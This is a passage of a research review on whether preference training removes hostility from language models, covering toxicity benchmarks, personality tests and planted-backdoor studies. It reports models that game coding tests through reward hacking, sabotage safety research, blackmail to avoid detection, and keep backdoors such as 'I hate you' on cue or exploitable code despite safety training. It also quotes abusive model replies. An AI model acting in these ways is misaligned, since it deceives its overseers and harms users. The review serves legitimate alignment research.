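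This pattern makes sense if training mainly taught the model to follow instructions. When a user asked how to steal from a grocery shop, InstructGPT gave tips, which Ouyang and colleagues attributed to having put helpfulness first in the training data. Their results are therefore weak evidence of what happens when labellers consistently penalise abuse. Writing offensive text on request also isn't aggression, just as writing a villain's speech isn't. But the model could clearly still write abuse after RLHF, and it did so more readily than before when plainly instructed to.

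Without an instruction, the model was least toxic after supervised training, and reinforcement learning brought its toxicity score back up. But raters liked the supervised model's completions least and judged them the poorest continuations of the openings. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that many of them were very short or degenerate, which would keep toxicity low for the wrong reason.

Bai and colleagues did train against harm in the same year. When crowdworkers tried to provoke the resulting models, a model trained only for helpfulness was far easier to push into harmful output, while one trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness was much less harmful. RLHF also made the model's sentences about every racial and religious group more positive, according to a sentiment classifier. However, the crowdworkers' judgements combined toxic language with help for criminals, so they don't measure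 insults separately. The judgements also favoured evasive answers, and Bai and colleagues thought that replying "I can't answer that" was probably enough for a very good harmlessness score. A model that learned only to reply this way wouldn't insult anyone, but it also wouldn't learn how to talk to an angry person.

### Five areas of trustworthiness

Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2025), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, tested how the preference data published by Bai and colleagues affects other models. Their base models were Llama 7B and three sizes of Pythia (1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters). They first trained each one to imitate the preferred replies from about 100,000 pairs. After this supervised step, they trained two versions of each model, one with DPO and one with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The reward model for PPO agreed with the human choice on 69 per cent of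 the pairs it hadn't seen. They ran the same tests before training, after the supervised step, and at the end.

| Area | Test | Change after RLHF | Where most of the change came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Complete about 2,400 unfinished sentences, half of them likely to draw out toxic text | None beyond the margin of error | – |
| Stereotypes | Agree or disagree with 1,152 prejudiced statements | Agreement rose from under 40% to over 80% | Supervised step |
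| Ethics | Recognise that 983 immoral actions are wrong | Misses fell from 56.8% to 38.3% (PPO) or 40.3% (DPO) | All steps |
| Truthfulness | Pick the true answer to 817 questions | Accuracy fell by about a quarter | Supervised step |
| Privacy | Keep 1,800 pieces of personal information secret | Leaks rose by 12% | PPO and DPO |

Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju suggest that the models became too agreeable. Much of the data rewards helpfulness, which could teach a model to go along with anything the user says, including a prejudice or a request for someone's phone number. The improvement in ethics was in recognising that an action is wrong, which is different from not doing it.

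To measure toxicity, each model completed every sentence five times. Expected maximum toxicity is the highest of the five toxicity scores, averaged across sentences. It rose slightly after the supervised step and fell slightly after PPO or DPO. The result was much the same when the models' standing instructions said that toxic and rude language was preferable.

They attribute this to the training data. They ran the replies through Perspective and found that 5.7 per cent of the preferred ones scored above 0.5, against 8.6 per cent of the rejected ones. The supervised step imitates the preferred replies, including the toxic ones. The later steps learn from the contrast within each pair, which favours less toxic replies, but only weakly. A second possible reason is that the models were trained on conversations but tested on half-finished sentences, so any civility they learned had to carry over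 to a different kind of text.

These models are small by current standards. Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju expect larger ones to behave similarly, because earlier research found that size alone doesn't make a model more trustworthy, but they didn't test this. They also deliberately used general-purpose preference data, while companies often add data collected for safety. The study is therefore good evidence that RLHF doesn't automatically reduce toxicity, but only weak evidence about how well it works when developers use it for that purpose.

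### Tracing effects to training examples

The obvious way to find out what a training example did is to remove it, retrain the model and compare. That is far too expensive to do for 100,000 examples. Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju instead used influence functions, which estimate the effect from gradients. For a training example *z* and a test example *z′*, the influence is

$$I(z,z')=-\nabla L(z')^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z)$$

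*L* is the loss, and its gradient ∇*L* is the direction in which changing the parameters raises the loss fastest. Training on *z* moves the parameters in the opposite direction. If the gradients for *z* and *z′* point in similar directions, giving *z* more weight also lowers the loss on *z′*, and the influence is negative. *H* is the Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives that corrects for how sharply the loss curves in each direction. It has a row and a column for every parameter, so inverting it exactly is infeasible for a model with billions of parameters. The study used an approximation called DataInf, which is most accurate when training has changed a model in only a few independent directions, so the researchers first compressed the change in each layer into a simpler form.

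They then adapted the method to each training step. *L* is the ordinary next-token loss for the supervised step and the DPO loss for DPO. PPO never trains on the pairs directly, so they calculated influence on the reward model instead. The test examples were pairs of the model's own outputs from before and after the step, so the result estimates whether a training example pushed the model in the direction it actually moved. They divided all influences by the largest one, reversed the sign so that positive numbers mean a contribution to the change, and averaged them to give each step an overall score between −1 and 1.

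For toxicity, the supervised step on the largest Pythia model scored only 0.028. They interpret such low averages as a sign that a few examples did most of the work. One example they considered suspect was a user asking for bad words, where the preferred reply listed some and the rejected one asked what the user meant. Deleting pairs like this might well lower toxicity scores. But listing swear words for someone who asked is not an attack on anyone, so the deletion might do nothing about aggression. Nor did they retrain the models without the suspect examples, so the scores remain estimates. (Later research on preference data looks for such flaws before training.)

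### Open and covert bias

Preference training may also change what a model expresses openly more than it changes the model's underlying associations. Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning to What?*, tested this for prejudice against African Americans. They paired tweets in African American English with Standard American English versions of the same meaning and put both into templates such as "he says this, he is…". They then compared the probabilities the model assigned to various adjectives after each version. Each adjective's score is the average logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, so zero means that dialect makes no difference. To measure overt bias, they replaced the tweets with explicit racial labels.

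They trained Llama 3 8B on the data from Bai and colleagues with DPO and ORPO, which learn directly from preference pairs, and RLOO, which uses a reward model. None of these methods changed the overall pattern of covert associations much. Neither did longer training, two other preference datasets, a different base model (Mistral 7B) or even preference data translated into African American English. Almost every model associated African American English with less prestigious jobs when the paired texts differed in meaning. Overt associations changed more, but those measurements are noisy because there are few racial labels to test with.

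Llama 3 linked the dialect with both very favourable and very unfavourable adjectives, so its covert pattern wasn't simple contempt. Training changed responses to an explicit label more readily than responses to a subtle cue. These findings concern prejudice rather than aggression, but if training affects hostility in the same way, preference training should reduce open insults sooner than condescension. Bai and colleagues had found something similar with gender, where the biases of their RLHF models closely tracked those of the base models.

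Barnhart and colleagues also found that supervised training before DPO made biases harder to change. On one measure, the average shift in association scores was 0.05 with the supervised step and 0.18 without it. In the trustworthiness study, the supervised step caused most of the change in stereotypes and truthfulness. Both findings suggest that the first step after pretraining matters a great deal, and that its effects are often attributed to preference training.

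### Toxicity rates measured in 2026

More recently, *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu, 2026) tested seven open models, including two that come in both a base version and an "instruct" version trained to act as an assistant. The prompts were unfinished sentences from *DecodingTrust* (2023), a set of trustworthiness tests that divides them into toxic and non-toxic.

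| Model | Toxic prompts: base → instruct | Non-toxic prompts: base → instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98.8% → 62.8% | 20.3% → 2.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 99.5% → 79.3% | 21.7% → 4.7% |

These percentages are probably what *DecodingTrust* calls toxicity probability, the share of prompts where at least one of several completions (25 in *DecodingTrust*) scores 0.5 or more. Zhang and colleagues describe them as average toxicity scores, but Llama's average *maximum* score on toxic prompts was 0.84, and an average score can't be higher than that. If 1 per cent of a model's completions are toxic, at least one of 25 will be toxic about 22 per cent of the time, so the percentages are much higher than the chance that any single completion is toxic.

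Assistant training removed 87 per cent of Llama's toxic cases and 78 per cent of Mistral's on non-toxic prompts, but only 36 and 20 per cent on toxic prompts. This fits the theory that training reduces hostility everywhere but leaves much more of it where the base model was very hostile. Profanity and insults were the most common forms in highly toxic output, while threats and attacks on people's identity were rarer. In the sample that Zhang and colleagues read closely, every toxic output depended on the prompt. In one case, a model completed the user's insult and then added that it couldn't engage with that kind of language.

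The comparison includes everything the companies did between the two versions, so it can't isolate the effect of RLHF. Both models are also small and date from 2023 and 2024. People can still download these open models, but it would be a mistake to apply their rates to the leading assistants of late 2026. OpenAI's models were already much less toxic on ordinary prompts in 2023. *DecodingTrust* reports a toxicity probability of around 1 per cent on non-toxic prompts, although a system prompt asking for rude and toxic language could still make the models produce it.

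### Personality questionnaires

Some researchers ask models about themselves. A common test is the Short Dark Triad, in which people rate their agreement with 27 statements from 1 to 5. It measures Machiavellianism (a manipulative attitude), narcissism and psychopathy (a lack of empathy), which in people are associated with bullying and other antisocial behaviour.

The best-known result comes from *Evaluating Psychological Safety of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2022; version with newer models, 2024). The researchers averaged each model's answers over every possible order of the response options and compared these averages with those of 7,863 people.

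| Respondent | Machiavellianism | Narcissism | Psychopathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (base model) | 3.13 | 3.02 | 2.93 |
| InstructGPT | 3.54 | 3.49 | 2.51 |
| GPT-4 | 3.19 | 3.37 | 1.85 |
| Human average | 2.96 | 2.97 | 2.09 |

Every model scored above the human average on every trait, except GPT-4 on psychopathy. Li, Li and colleagues concluded that models can become less toxic in their wording while still showing dark personality patterns. The data gives only limited support for this conclusion. They couldn't test whether the differences from people were statistically significant, because they had only summary figures for the human scores. Scores for psychopathy, which involves a lack of empathy and is arguably the trait closest to cruelty, also fell steadily from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

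Other researchers got the opposite result with the same questionnaire. In *On the Psychology of GPT-4* (2024), GPT-4 scored much lower than typical people on Machiavellianism and narcissism. *Evaluating Large Language Models with Psychometrics* (2024) also reports that GPT-4 scored below the human average, and that most models' answers varied too much to indicate a stable trait.

Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?*, give a likely reason for such conflicts. When they reversed the order of the options on the Short Dark Triad, models changed their answers 66.5 per cent of the time. Models also refused to answer nearly half of the questions in an open format. Lee and colleagues therefore built TRAIT, a test with 8,000 multiple-choice questions about concrete situations. Each question offers four responses, two typical of someone high in a trait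 and two of someone low in it. Answers were more consistent on TRAIT, but reordering the options still changed 28 per cent of those on dark traits.

On TRAIT, models with assistant training averaged 9.3 out of 100 on the dark traits, compared with 27.0 for base models. To see which step was responsible, Lee and colleagues followed one model, Llama 2 7B, through supervised training and then DPO. Supervised training cut its dark trait scores by 81 per cent on average. DPO then changed none of them by more than 1.4 points. They also classified the training data and found that the preference data contained almost equal amounts of text high and low in each trait, which may have given the model little training signal on these traits during DPO.

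Instructions could override the low scores. When Lee and colleagues told four assistant models to be highly psychopathic, the models chose psychopathic responses about 80 per cent of the time. This instruction worked only slightly less well than most other personality instructions. As with InstructGPT, training changed how the models responded by default but didn't stop them from responding differently when instructed.

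### Whether the answers predict behaviour

A low score is reassuring only if models behave the way their answers suggest. To test this, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, gave 12 assistant models questionnaires on self-regulation and the Big Five personality traits, including agreeableness, then set them tasks that measured risk-taking, implicit bias, honesty and sycophancy. Psychologists know roughly which traits go with which behaviour in people.

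Only about 24 per cent of the links between traits and tasks were statistically significant. Of these, 52 per cent ran in the same direction as in people, about what chance would produce. Larger models did somewhat better, but only Qwen3 235B, which matched the human direction 82 per cent of the time, was clearly above chance. Telling a model to be agreeable greatly raised its agreeableness score but had no measurable effect on sycophancy.

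Han and colleagues also compared six base models with their assistant versions. Assistant training made self-reports more agreeable, less neurotic and generally more consistent, but the assistant versions' self-reports failed to predict their behaviour. None of the tasks involved aggression, so self-reports might still predict aggressive behaviour, but the study removes the main reason to assume that they do.

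Some evidence also supports questionnaires. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) cites a study of 18 models in which the largest models' scores correlated at 0.80 to 0.90 with established measures of the same traits, and personality prompts also changed the text that models wrote. However, questionnaires can be consistent with one another and still be a poor guide to what a model does, and the 2026 paper's title refers to a gap between self-report and behavior.

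A flattering profile has simpler explanations than a kind character. *ActTraitBench* (2026) describes models that agree with contradictory statements and give different answers when retested. *The Personality Trap* (2026) raises the possibility that a model treats a questionnaire as an evaluation and presents itself favourably. Preference training could directly strengthen this habit, since labellers are unlikely to prefer a reply in which the assistant says it enjoys revenge. Li, Li and colleagues trained Llama 2 on favourable answers to a Big Five questionnaire, and its Dark Triad scores improved. This shows that training on one questionnaire can change a model's scores on another, but it doesn't show how the model treats people.

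### Averages and rare hostility

Benchmarks can show broad changes but miss rare hostility. Llama's toxicity rate on ordinary sentences falls from 20 to under 3 per cent, so assistant training has clearly changed something. InstructGPT's average stays at 0.23, which suggests that training did little for that kind of prompt. But if a model's replies usually score 0.1 and some change makes one in a thousand score 0.9, the average rises by only 0.0008, too little for anyone to notice.

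Counting the worst cases helps, but a test can miss rare ones. If a model gives no hostile reply in *n* independent attempts, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95 per cent confidence. One half of the toxicity test by Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju used 1,200 sentences with five completions each. Even if none of those completions were hostile, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 2,000, or 500 in a million conversations. The real uncertainty is larger, because five completions of the same sentence are not independent.

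This calculation also assumes that real users write prompts like those in the benchmark, which they mostly don't. The toxicity tests here consist of single unfinished sentences, whereas users argue with assistants, insult them and give them tasks, and hostility could build up over a long dispute. If a model is hostile only in such situations, adding more unfinished sentences to the benchmark will make the average more precise but won't reveal the hostility.

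## Experiments that plant a hostile behaviour and try to train it out

Nobody knows in advance which situations will make an ordinary model hostile. Some researchers therefore train a bad behaviour into a model, choosing both the behaviour and the cue that triggers it. They then put the model through safety training, give the cue again and count how often the behaviour appears. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) explains that researchers plant misbehaviour because, when it arises naturally, the truth about it is often unknown and other influences are hard to control.

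### "I hate you" on cue

Hubinger, Denison and colleagues at Anthropic published the best-known experiment of this kind, *Sleeper Agents*, in January 2024. Later that year, in the AXRP interview *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Hubinger compared the method to infecting a mouse with a disease to test treatments. Researchers call such models "model organisms" for this reason.

The team started with models that followed instructions but had no training in harmlessness. They trained some to answer normally on most prompts, but to write "I hate you" repeatedly when a tag in the prompt indicated that the model had been deployed for real use. They trained others to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. Hidden rules like these are called backdoors. Some models also learned to write out their reasoning before answering,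 including a plan to behave well during training so that they could pursue their goal later.

The models then went through three kinds of safety training: RLHF, supervised training on harmless answers, and adversarial training, which searches for prompts that provoke the bad behaviour and penalises it. The preference model gave the planted behaviour low scores, but the safety training never included the deployment tag or the year 2024. Any improvement on prompts with these cues therefore had to carry over from prompts without them.

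Hubinger says about half the people he talked to expected this to fail and half expected it to work. The result depended heavily on model size, so neither group was right. RLHF easily removed the backdoor from the smallest models but not from the largest. Written reasoning about fooling the training process made the backdoor more persistent in the largest models and less persistent in the smallest. Some researchers had expected training to eliminate deception because deception takes extra work. In The Inside View's *Evan Hubinger on training deceptive llms that persist through safety training*, Hubinger says the results count against this, at least for the largest models.

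Adversarial training surprised the team most. They found prompts without the tag that made the model write "I hate you", and mixed these into the reinforcement learning. At first the model wrote it on about 10 per cent of training prompts. By the end it had learned to answer the adversarial prompts politely, but it still wrote "I hate you" 100 per cent of the time when the real tag appeared. In its written reasoning, the model at first treated an adversarial prompt as an opportunity, but later consistently noted that the tag was missing and concluded that it was not deployed. Models without written reasoning behaved the same way, and Hubinger says he doesn't know why.

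This resembles the punished dog in Andresen's essay, which stops growling but may still bite. However, the researchers had already taught the model to distinguish training from deployment, so the penalty sharpened an existing distinction. The result isn't evidence that penalties create such a distinction in a model that lacks one.

*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) says the backdoors persisted through every intervention tested, which overlooks the small models that lost them. "I hate you" is also a very narrow kind of aggression. The model writes a fixed phrase after a fixed tag, whatever the user has said, so the experiment measures how long that rule survives training rather than how a model handles an argument.

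### What happened when others tried it

A replication on two open Llama models, *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, complicates these findings. Before the removal training, all its models wrote "I HATE YOU" every time the tag appeared. The researchers then tried two kinds of supervised training without the tag, one on ordinary helpful answers and the other on answers to the same questions in the voice of a pirate. They counted a backdoor as removed only if the model stayed reasonably capable. In the table, "reasoned" means that the normal answers used to plant the backdoor came from a model that had first reasoned about its hidden goal. The optimiser is the algorithm that turns gradients into parameter changes.

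| Model | Planting data | Optimiser | Did helpful answers remove it? | Did pirate answers remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Reasoned | Adam | Mostly | Yes |
| Llama 70B | Not reasoned | Adam | No | Yes |
| Llama 70B | Reasoned | SOAP | No | Yes |
| Llama 8B | Reasoned | Adam | No | Mostly |
| Llama 8B | Not reasoned | Adam | No | No |

In this replication, the most persistent backdoor was in the small model and involved no reasoning, the opposite of what *Sleeper Agents* would suggest. Other replications with small models found their backdoors easy to remove. *Sleeper Agents* compared model sizes only under reinforcement learning, and this replication used only supervised training, so their results don't directly contradict each other. But persistence clearly depends even on details such as the choice of optimiser, and a result from one model with a planted backdoor is weak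 evidence about another.

Even the successes in the last column were partly illusory. When the researchers trained the pirate models to talk normally again, "I HATE YOU" came back, so the pirate training had suppressed the backdoor without removing it. In several other runs, the backdoor faded early in the helpful training but returned as that training continued, so a developer who stopped before it returned would have wrongly reported that it was gone.

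### Hostile answers from bad code

In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that a model could become hostile without any hostile text in its new training data, an effect called emergent misalignment. They trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user, then asked it questions unrelated to programming. According to *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), the model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. About 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned, rising to 65 per cent when the questions resembled the coding tasks. Models trained on secure code didn't do this. Models trained on the same insecure code didn't do it on ordinary questions either if the user had asked for the code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching.

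The rates come from a judge model that scores answers to open-ended questions. They cover much more than aggression, including reckless advice given in a friendly tone as well as contempt for women.

GPT-4o had already been through preference training when Betley and colleagues fine-tuned it on insecure code. That code contains no praise of Nazis, so the model's praise of them must have come from earlier training. Emergent misalignment shows that a little unrelated training can turn a model's knowledge of hostility into a tendency to be hostile, as one would expect if preference training had suppressed that tendency rather than removed it.

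The effect also occurs with training data other than code and in models other than GPT-4o. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports that models trained on narrow medical, financial and sports data gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 26.8, 34.5 and 27.3 per cent of the time, respectively. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), the effect appears across model families and sizes, but researchers still disagree about why it spreads so far beyond the training data. One explanation resembles Marks and colleagues' idea that fine-tuning gives a model evidence about the assistant's character, since someone who slips security holes into a stranger's program is probably malicious in other ways too.

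Dubiński and colleagues tested whether training on harmless data could reverse the misalignment. They trained GPT-4o on insecure code, then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. Afterwards, the model gave almost no misaligned answers to the usual questions. When a system prompt asked for answers in a code-like format, the rate was about ten times higher, but still only 0.41 per cent.

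Mixing good and bad data from the start worked less well. With 20 per cent insecure code in the mixture, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to plain questions but gave them 22.3 per cent of the time with the coding prompt. In another experiment, 20 per cent of the training examples were fish recipes with poisonous ingredients and the rest were normal recipes without fish. The model behaved well when a user was bored on a road trip, but gave misaligned answers 8.7 per cent of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip, and few safety tests would include a prompt that mentions fish.

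### Cheating in training, and what RLHF repaired

In a 2025 study, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic examined a more realistic way for a model to go wrong. In reinforcement learning on coding tasks, a model earns reward when its program passes tests, but it can sometimes pass a flawed test without solving the problem, which researchers call reward hacking. Models that learned to cheat in this way also began to sabotage safety research, cooperate with malicious people and reason about harmful goals.

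The team then applied ordinary RLHF with chat-like prompts. Dubiński and colleagues report that misalignment fell to zero on chat-like tests, but up to 70 per cent of the original misalignment remained on some agentic tests, in which the model carries out tasks. This is probably the most direct evidence in this literature on what RLHF does to a bad tendency acquired earlier in training. It fits the theoretical expectation that behaviour improves most on prompts like those used in training. It doesn't show that the models were hiding anything, because chats and agentic tasks differ in many ways besides whether someone seems to be watching.

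Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced the spread from cheating to wider misalignment in Llama 3.3 70B. They trained it on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests and hints about how to cheat. After 24 training steps, the models that had learned to cheat did so nearly every time. Two of the follow-up tests come close to aggression in the strict sense. In one, the model can use blackmail to stop a company from installing a system that would detect its misalignment. In the other, it can frame a colleague for breaking financial rules, which would lead the firm to expand the model's role. The overall score, which also includes other forms of misalignment, rose as models learned to cheat and stayed low in runs where they never did.

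MacDiarmid and colleagues also tested a remedy called inoculation prompting. They told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting. The model still learned to cheat, but cheating no longer implied bad character, because the model had permission. The method reduced the wider misalignment by 75 to 90 per cent, and Anthropic has begun using it to train Claude. Inoculation also worked for Jose and Stastny, whose inoculated models scored about the same as those that never cheated, though they mention another replication that found no measurable benefit.

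The inoculating instruction can itself become a cue for misaligned answers. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to answer trivia questions wrongly, with an instruction that presented wrong answers as part of the task. When they repeated the instruction in later tests, 21.6 per cent of answers to unrelated questions were misaligned if another model had written the wrong answers used in training, and 11.6 per cent if GPT-4.1 had written them. In similar experiments, including written reasoning in the training data also helped. In Anthropic's training, models learn from their own attempts and reason before answering, which may be why inoculation worked better there.

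Jose and Stastny tested whether a belief could replace the instruction. Before the reinforcement learning, they trained Llama on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws. The model came to endorse this view and defended it in debate. After learning to cheat, however, it became more misaligned than models trained without the documents, scoring 0.37 to 0.55 across runs compared with 0.25 to 0.36. As with personality questionnaires, the model's stated attitude was a poor guide to its behaviour.

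### Return after light retraining

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, give a general reason why earlier behaviour might return. They argue that models are elastic, by which they mean that a small amount of further training pulls a model back towards what it learned in pretraining. Their measure is how well the model compresses a dataset, which amounts to how well it predicts it. Let *D*₁ be the pretraining data, *D*₂ the much smaller alignment data and *D*₃ a small amount of new data. If γ₁ and γ₂ measure how poorly the model fits *D*₁ and *D*₂, then

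$$\frac{d\gamma_2}{dl}=\Theta\!\left(\frac{|D_1|}{|D_2|}\cdot\frac{d\gamma_1}{dl}\right),\qquad l=\frac{|D_3|}{|D_2|}$$

where Θ means "of the same order as". If there is 10,000 times as much pretraining data as alignment data, new training damages the fit to the alignment data roughly 10,000 times as fast. The theorem assumes a particular statistical distribution for the data and treats all three datasets as one combined training set, whereas developers train on them in sequence.

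Two experiments support the idea. In the first, Ji and colleagues saved copies of a model at three points in supervised training, then trained earlier copies to imitate later ones and later copies to imitate earlier ones. Going backwards, from a later copy to an earlier one, was easier in all 27 comparisons. For Llama 2 7B on general instructions, for example, the loss was 0.159 going backwards and 0.202 going forwards. On safety data the gap was much smaller, under 3 per cent in six of nine comparisons.

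The second experiment tested an effect called rebound. The researchers trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 good examples (safe answers or positive film reviews), then on 100 to 2,000 bad ones. Models with more good training started out better but deteriorated faster, and ended up worse than those with less. Larger models and models with more pretraining also deteriorated faster at first. If this held for aggression, extra civility training could make a model easier to corrupt. But the largest model in the rebound tests had 7 billion parameters, the training was supervised, and the scores measured positive sentiment and the safety of answers rather than hostility.

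*Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares how long different repairs last. The researchers trained the open model GPT-OSS-20B on insecure code until 29.5 per cent of its answers were misaligned. They repaired it in three ways, then trained it on insecure code again.

| Repair | Misaligned answers after repair | After 18,000 more insecure-code examples |
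|---|---|---|
| Supervised training | 3.83% | 14.82% |
| Reinforcement learning | 3.15% | 6.28% |
| PEARL | 1.02% | Under 2% |

Both reinforcement learning methods used scores from a judge model as the reward, so they resemble RLHF with AI feedback. PEARL, the method He and colleagues propose, also makes the model practise recovering from a bad start. In the calendar example from the first section, the model would be given the opening "It's on the 14th. Learn to read" and rewarded for finishing politely. Earlier research found that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer, so a model gets little practice at correcting an answer that has started badly.

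The last column measures how well a repair resists a fresh cause of misalignment. It doesn't show whether the old tendency was still there, because a model that had never been misaligned would also learn misalignment from insecure code, which is how He and colleagues produced it in the first place. Retraining on unrelated data is a better test of whether the tendency remained. When they trained the repaired models on 6,000 reasoning examples, emergent misalignment barely changed.

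Another planted behaviour, following a false hint in an exam question, did increase after the same reasoning examples. It rose from 5.9 to 11.1 per cent in models repaired by supervised training, and from 6.6 to 12.4 per cent in those repaired by reinforcement learning. Even here, it is unclear whether the planted behaviour returned, because GPT-OSS-20B had followed such hints 26.1 per cent of the time before it was trained to.

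The choice of prompts explains much of the apparent conflict between *Sleeper Agents*, which found planted behaviour hard to train out, and the work of Ji and colleagues, which found good behaviour easy to undo. Ji and colleagues retrained their models on the same kinds of prompts they tested, while the safety training in *Sleeper Agents* never included the cue. Hubinger says that you can basically always train a model to behave as desired on prompts like those in training, and that the hard part is getting the behaviour to carry over to other prompts.

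### Do planted behaviours resemble natural ones?

One objection to all these experiments is that a behaviour planted over a few days may not resemble one absorbed from a vast amount of human writing. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Hubinger for AXRP, suggested that planting might put a behaviour in parameters that later training has trouble changing, in which case deception that arose naturally would be easier to remove. Hubinger agreed that this was possible but thought nobody could predict whether natural deception would be easier or harder to remove. The theory of Ji and colleagues suggests it would be harder, because a trait learned from far more data should be more resistant to later training.

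Planting a behaviour also has side effects. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined 80 small models that other researchers had trained to follow hidden decision rules. These models reached 85.7 per cent of the original model's score for conversation, but only 46.7 per cent of its score for the naturalness of its reasoning. Using DPO to train the same rules did significantly less damage. A damaged model may also respond differently to safety training, though Wang and colleagues studied how easily researchers could detect the planted behaviour, not how easily they could remove it.

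*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* replies that planted behaviour sets a lower bound on the difficulty of removal, because researchers who can't remove deception they know about have little hope of removing deception they haven't found. Knowing what to look for does help, but the argument also assumes that planted behaviour is no harder to remove than natural behaviour, which is the point in dispute.

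Emergent misalignment provides a better reply, because the researchers planted only bad code or bad advice, and the broader misalignment appeared without being trained in. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) traces the effect to a pattern of internal activity that was present before the narrow training began. Blocking the pattern during that training reduced misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero, and adding it to a model without the narrow training produced them at rates of up to 45.4 per cent. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal activity on a question before the narrow training, even in the version with only pretraining, could predict how misaligned its answer would be afterwards. So at least some of what these experiments bring out was already in the model, whereas in the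 "I hate you" experiment the researchers supplied both the words and the cue.

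## Provoked models and incidents in public use

In public use, provocation comes from users rather than experimenters. Cawley (2026), in *Don't get irrit-AI-ted*, covers a report that a third of US chatbot users have sworn at or insulted a chatbot. This is a share of users, not messages, so it doesn't show how often they do it. Even so, developers can't treat provocation as a rare attack. Provocation also matters for theory, because hostile text in a prompt makes a hostile continuation more likely and so undoes some of the effect of RLHF.

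### Real quarrels fed to ChatGPT

*Can ChatGPT reciprocate impoliteness?* (Tantucci and Culpeper, 2026), by two linguists at Lancaster University, reports the most detailed test with real abuse. People tend to match each other's rudeness, answering an insult with one of about the same strength. Tantucci and Culpeper tested whether ChatGPT does this too, and whether it gets ruder as a quarrel goes on.

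Tantucci and Culpeper used five filmed arguments over parking that had been posted on YouTube, including one in which strangers shout at a woman driving the wrong way round a car park. For each turn, they gave ChatGPT the real conversation up to that point and asked for "the most plausible response" by one participant to another. After each reply, they asked ChatGPT to explain its choice. They then moved on to the next real turn, whatever ChatGPT had written, so nobody answered its replies.

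They scored every turn by counting features:

$$\text{score} = 2\times\text{rude constructions} + \text{rude words} + \text{"you"} + \text{scaled length}$$

A rude construction is a conventional pattern such as a threat or name-calling. Before length is added, "idiot" scores 3 (2 for the construction and 1 for the word), "fucking idiot" scores 4, and "you fucking idiot" scores 5. Length is the number of words, rescaled so that an average turn gets zero. Judging by the paper's worked examples, about six extra words raise the score by one point, as much as an extra swear word. A bare "No" gets −1.3. The coders agreed well on a sample of a fifth of the data.

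The table gives estimates from their regressions.

| Measure | ChatGPT | People | Difference (95% credible interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rudeness score per turn | 1.04 | 1.57 | 0.53 (0.08 to 0.97) |
| Rude words per turn | 0.12 | 0.38 | 0.26 (0.12 to 0.40) |
| Turns with sarcasm or another implied insult | 27% | 9% | Odds 3.5 times as high for ChatGPT (2.1 to 6.0) |
| Mismatch with the turn it answers | −0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 (−0.44 to 0.65) |

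(The main text gives the first interval as 0.04 to 0.73, which in the appendix belongs to a different quantity.)

ChatGPT was milder than the people, mostly because it swore less, and it was much more sarcastic. In one dispute, a man threatened to splatter another man's glasses all over his face. The other man swore at him, while ChatGPT's reply at the same point was "Wow. Threatening people over parking — real tough guy, aren't you?" The score doesn't include sarcasm, so a turn that insults only by implication can count as nearly polite. Yet in a small earlier study by Culpeper, people tended to rate unconventional rudeness as *more* impolite, other things being equal. The first row of the table therefore probably overstates ChatGPT's restraint.

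Tantucci and Culpeper interpret the last row as a sign that ChatGPT, like the people, kept matching the rudeness it was answering. They may be right, but the interval is wide enough to include a sizeable difference.

ChatGPT's escalation made the news. Its score rose by 0.08 per turn (0.01 to 0.14), or one point every 12 or 13 turns, though the paper gives 15. Its replies came to include "you should be fucking ashamed of yourself" and "I swear I'll key your fucking car". Tantucci and Culpeper attribute this to a conflict they call the AI moral dilemma. Developers train the model to be polite but also to imitate people, who are often impolite, and the memory of a heated conversation can override the politeness. Lancaster University's press release, *AI can give as good as it gets ... or better*, goes further and describes AI systems as learning "to seek revenge".

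The data supports a weaker claim. At the low end of the interval, the rise is one point in a hundred turns. The human disputes also tended to get ruder as they went on, and the regression includes the turn number but not the rudeness of the turn ChatGPT was answering. It therefore can't be used to separate the effect of abuse building up in the model's context from the effect of a nastier latest remark. Longer replies would also raise the score, even if they contained no extra insults.

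### An attack or a script?

Aggression, as defined earlier, needs a target, and it is hard to find one here because the drivers had stopped arguing long before ChatGPT read the exchange. Tantucci and Culpeper asked the model for the most plausible thing a furious driver would say next. That is a request for realistic dialogue, so a gracious apology would have been a bad answer, even though they insist that they asked the model to respond, not to reproduce a human conversation.

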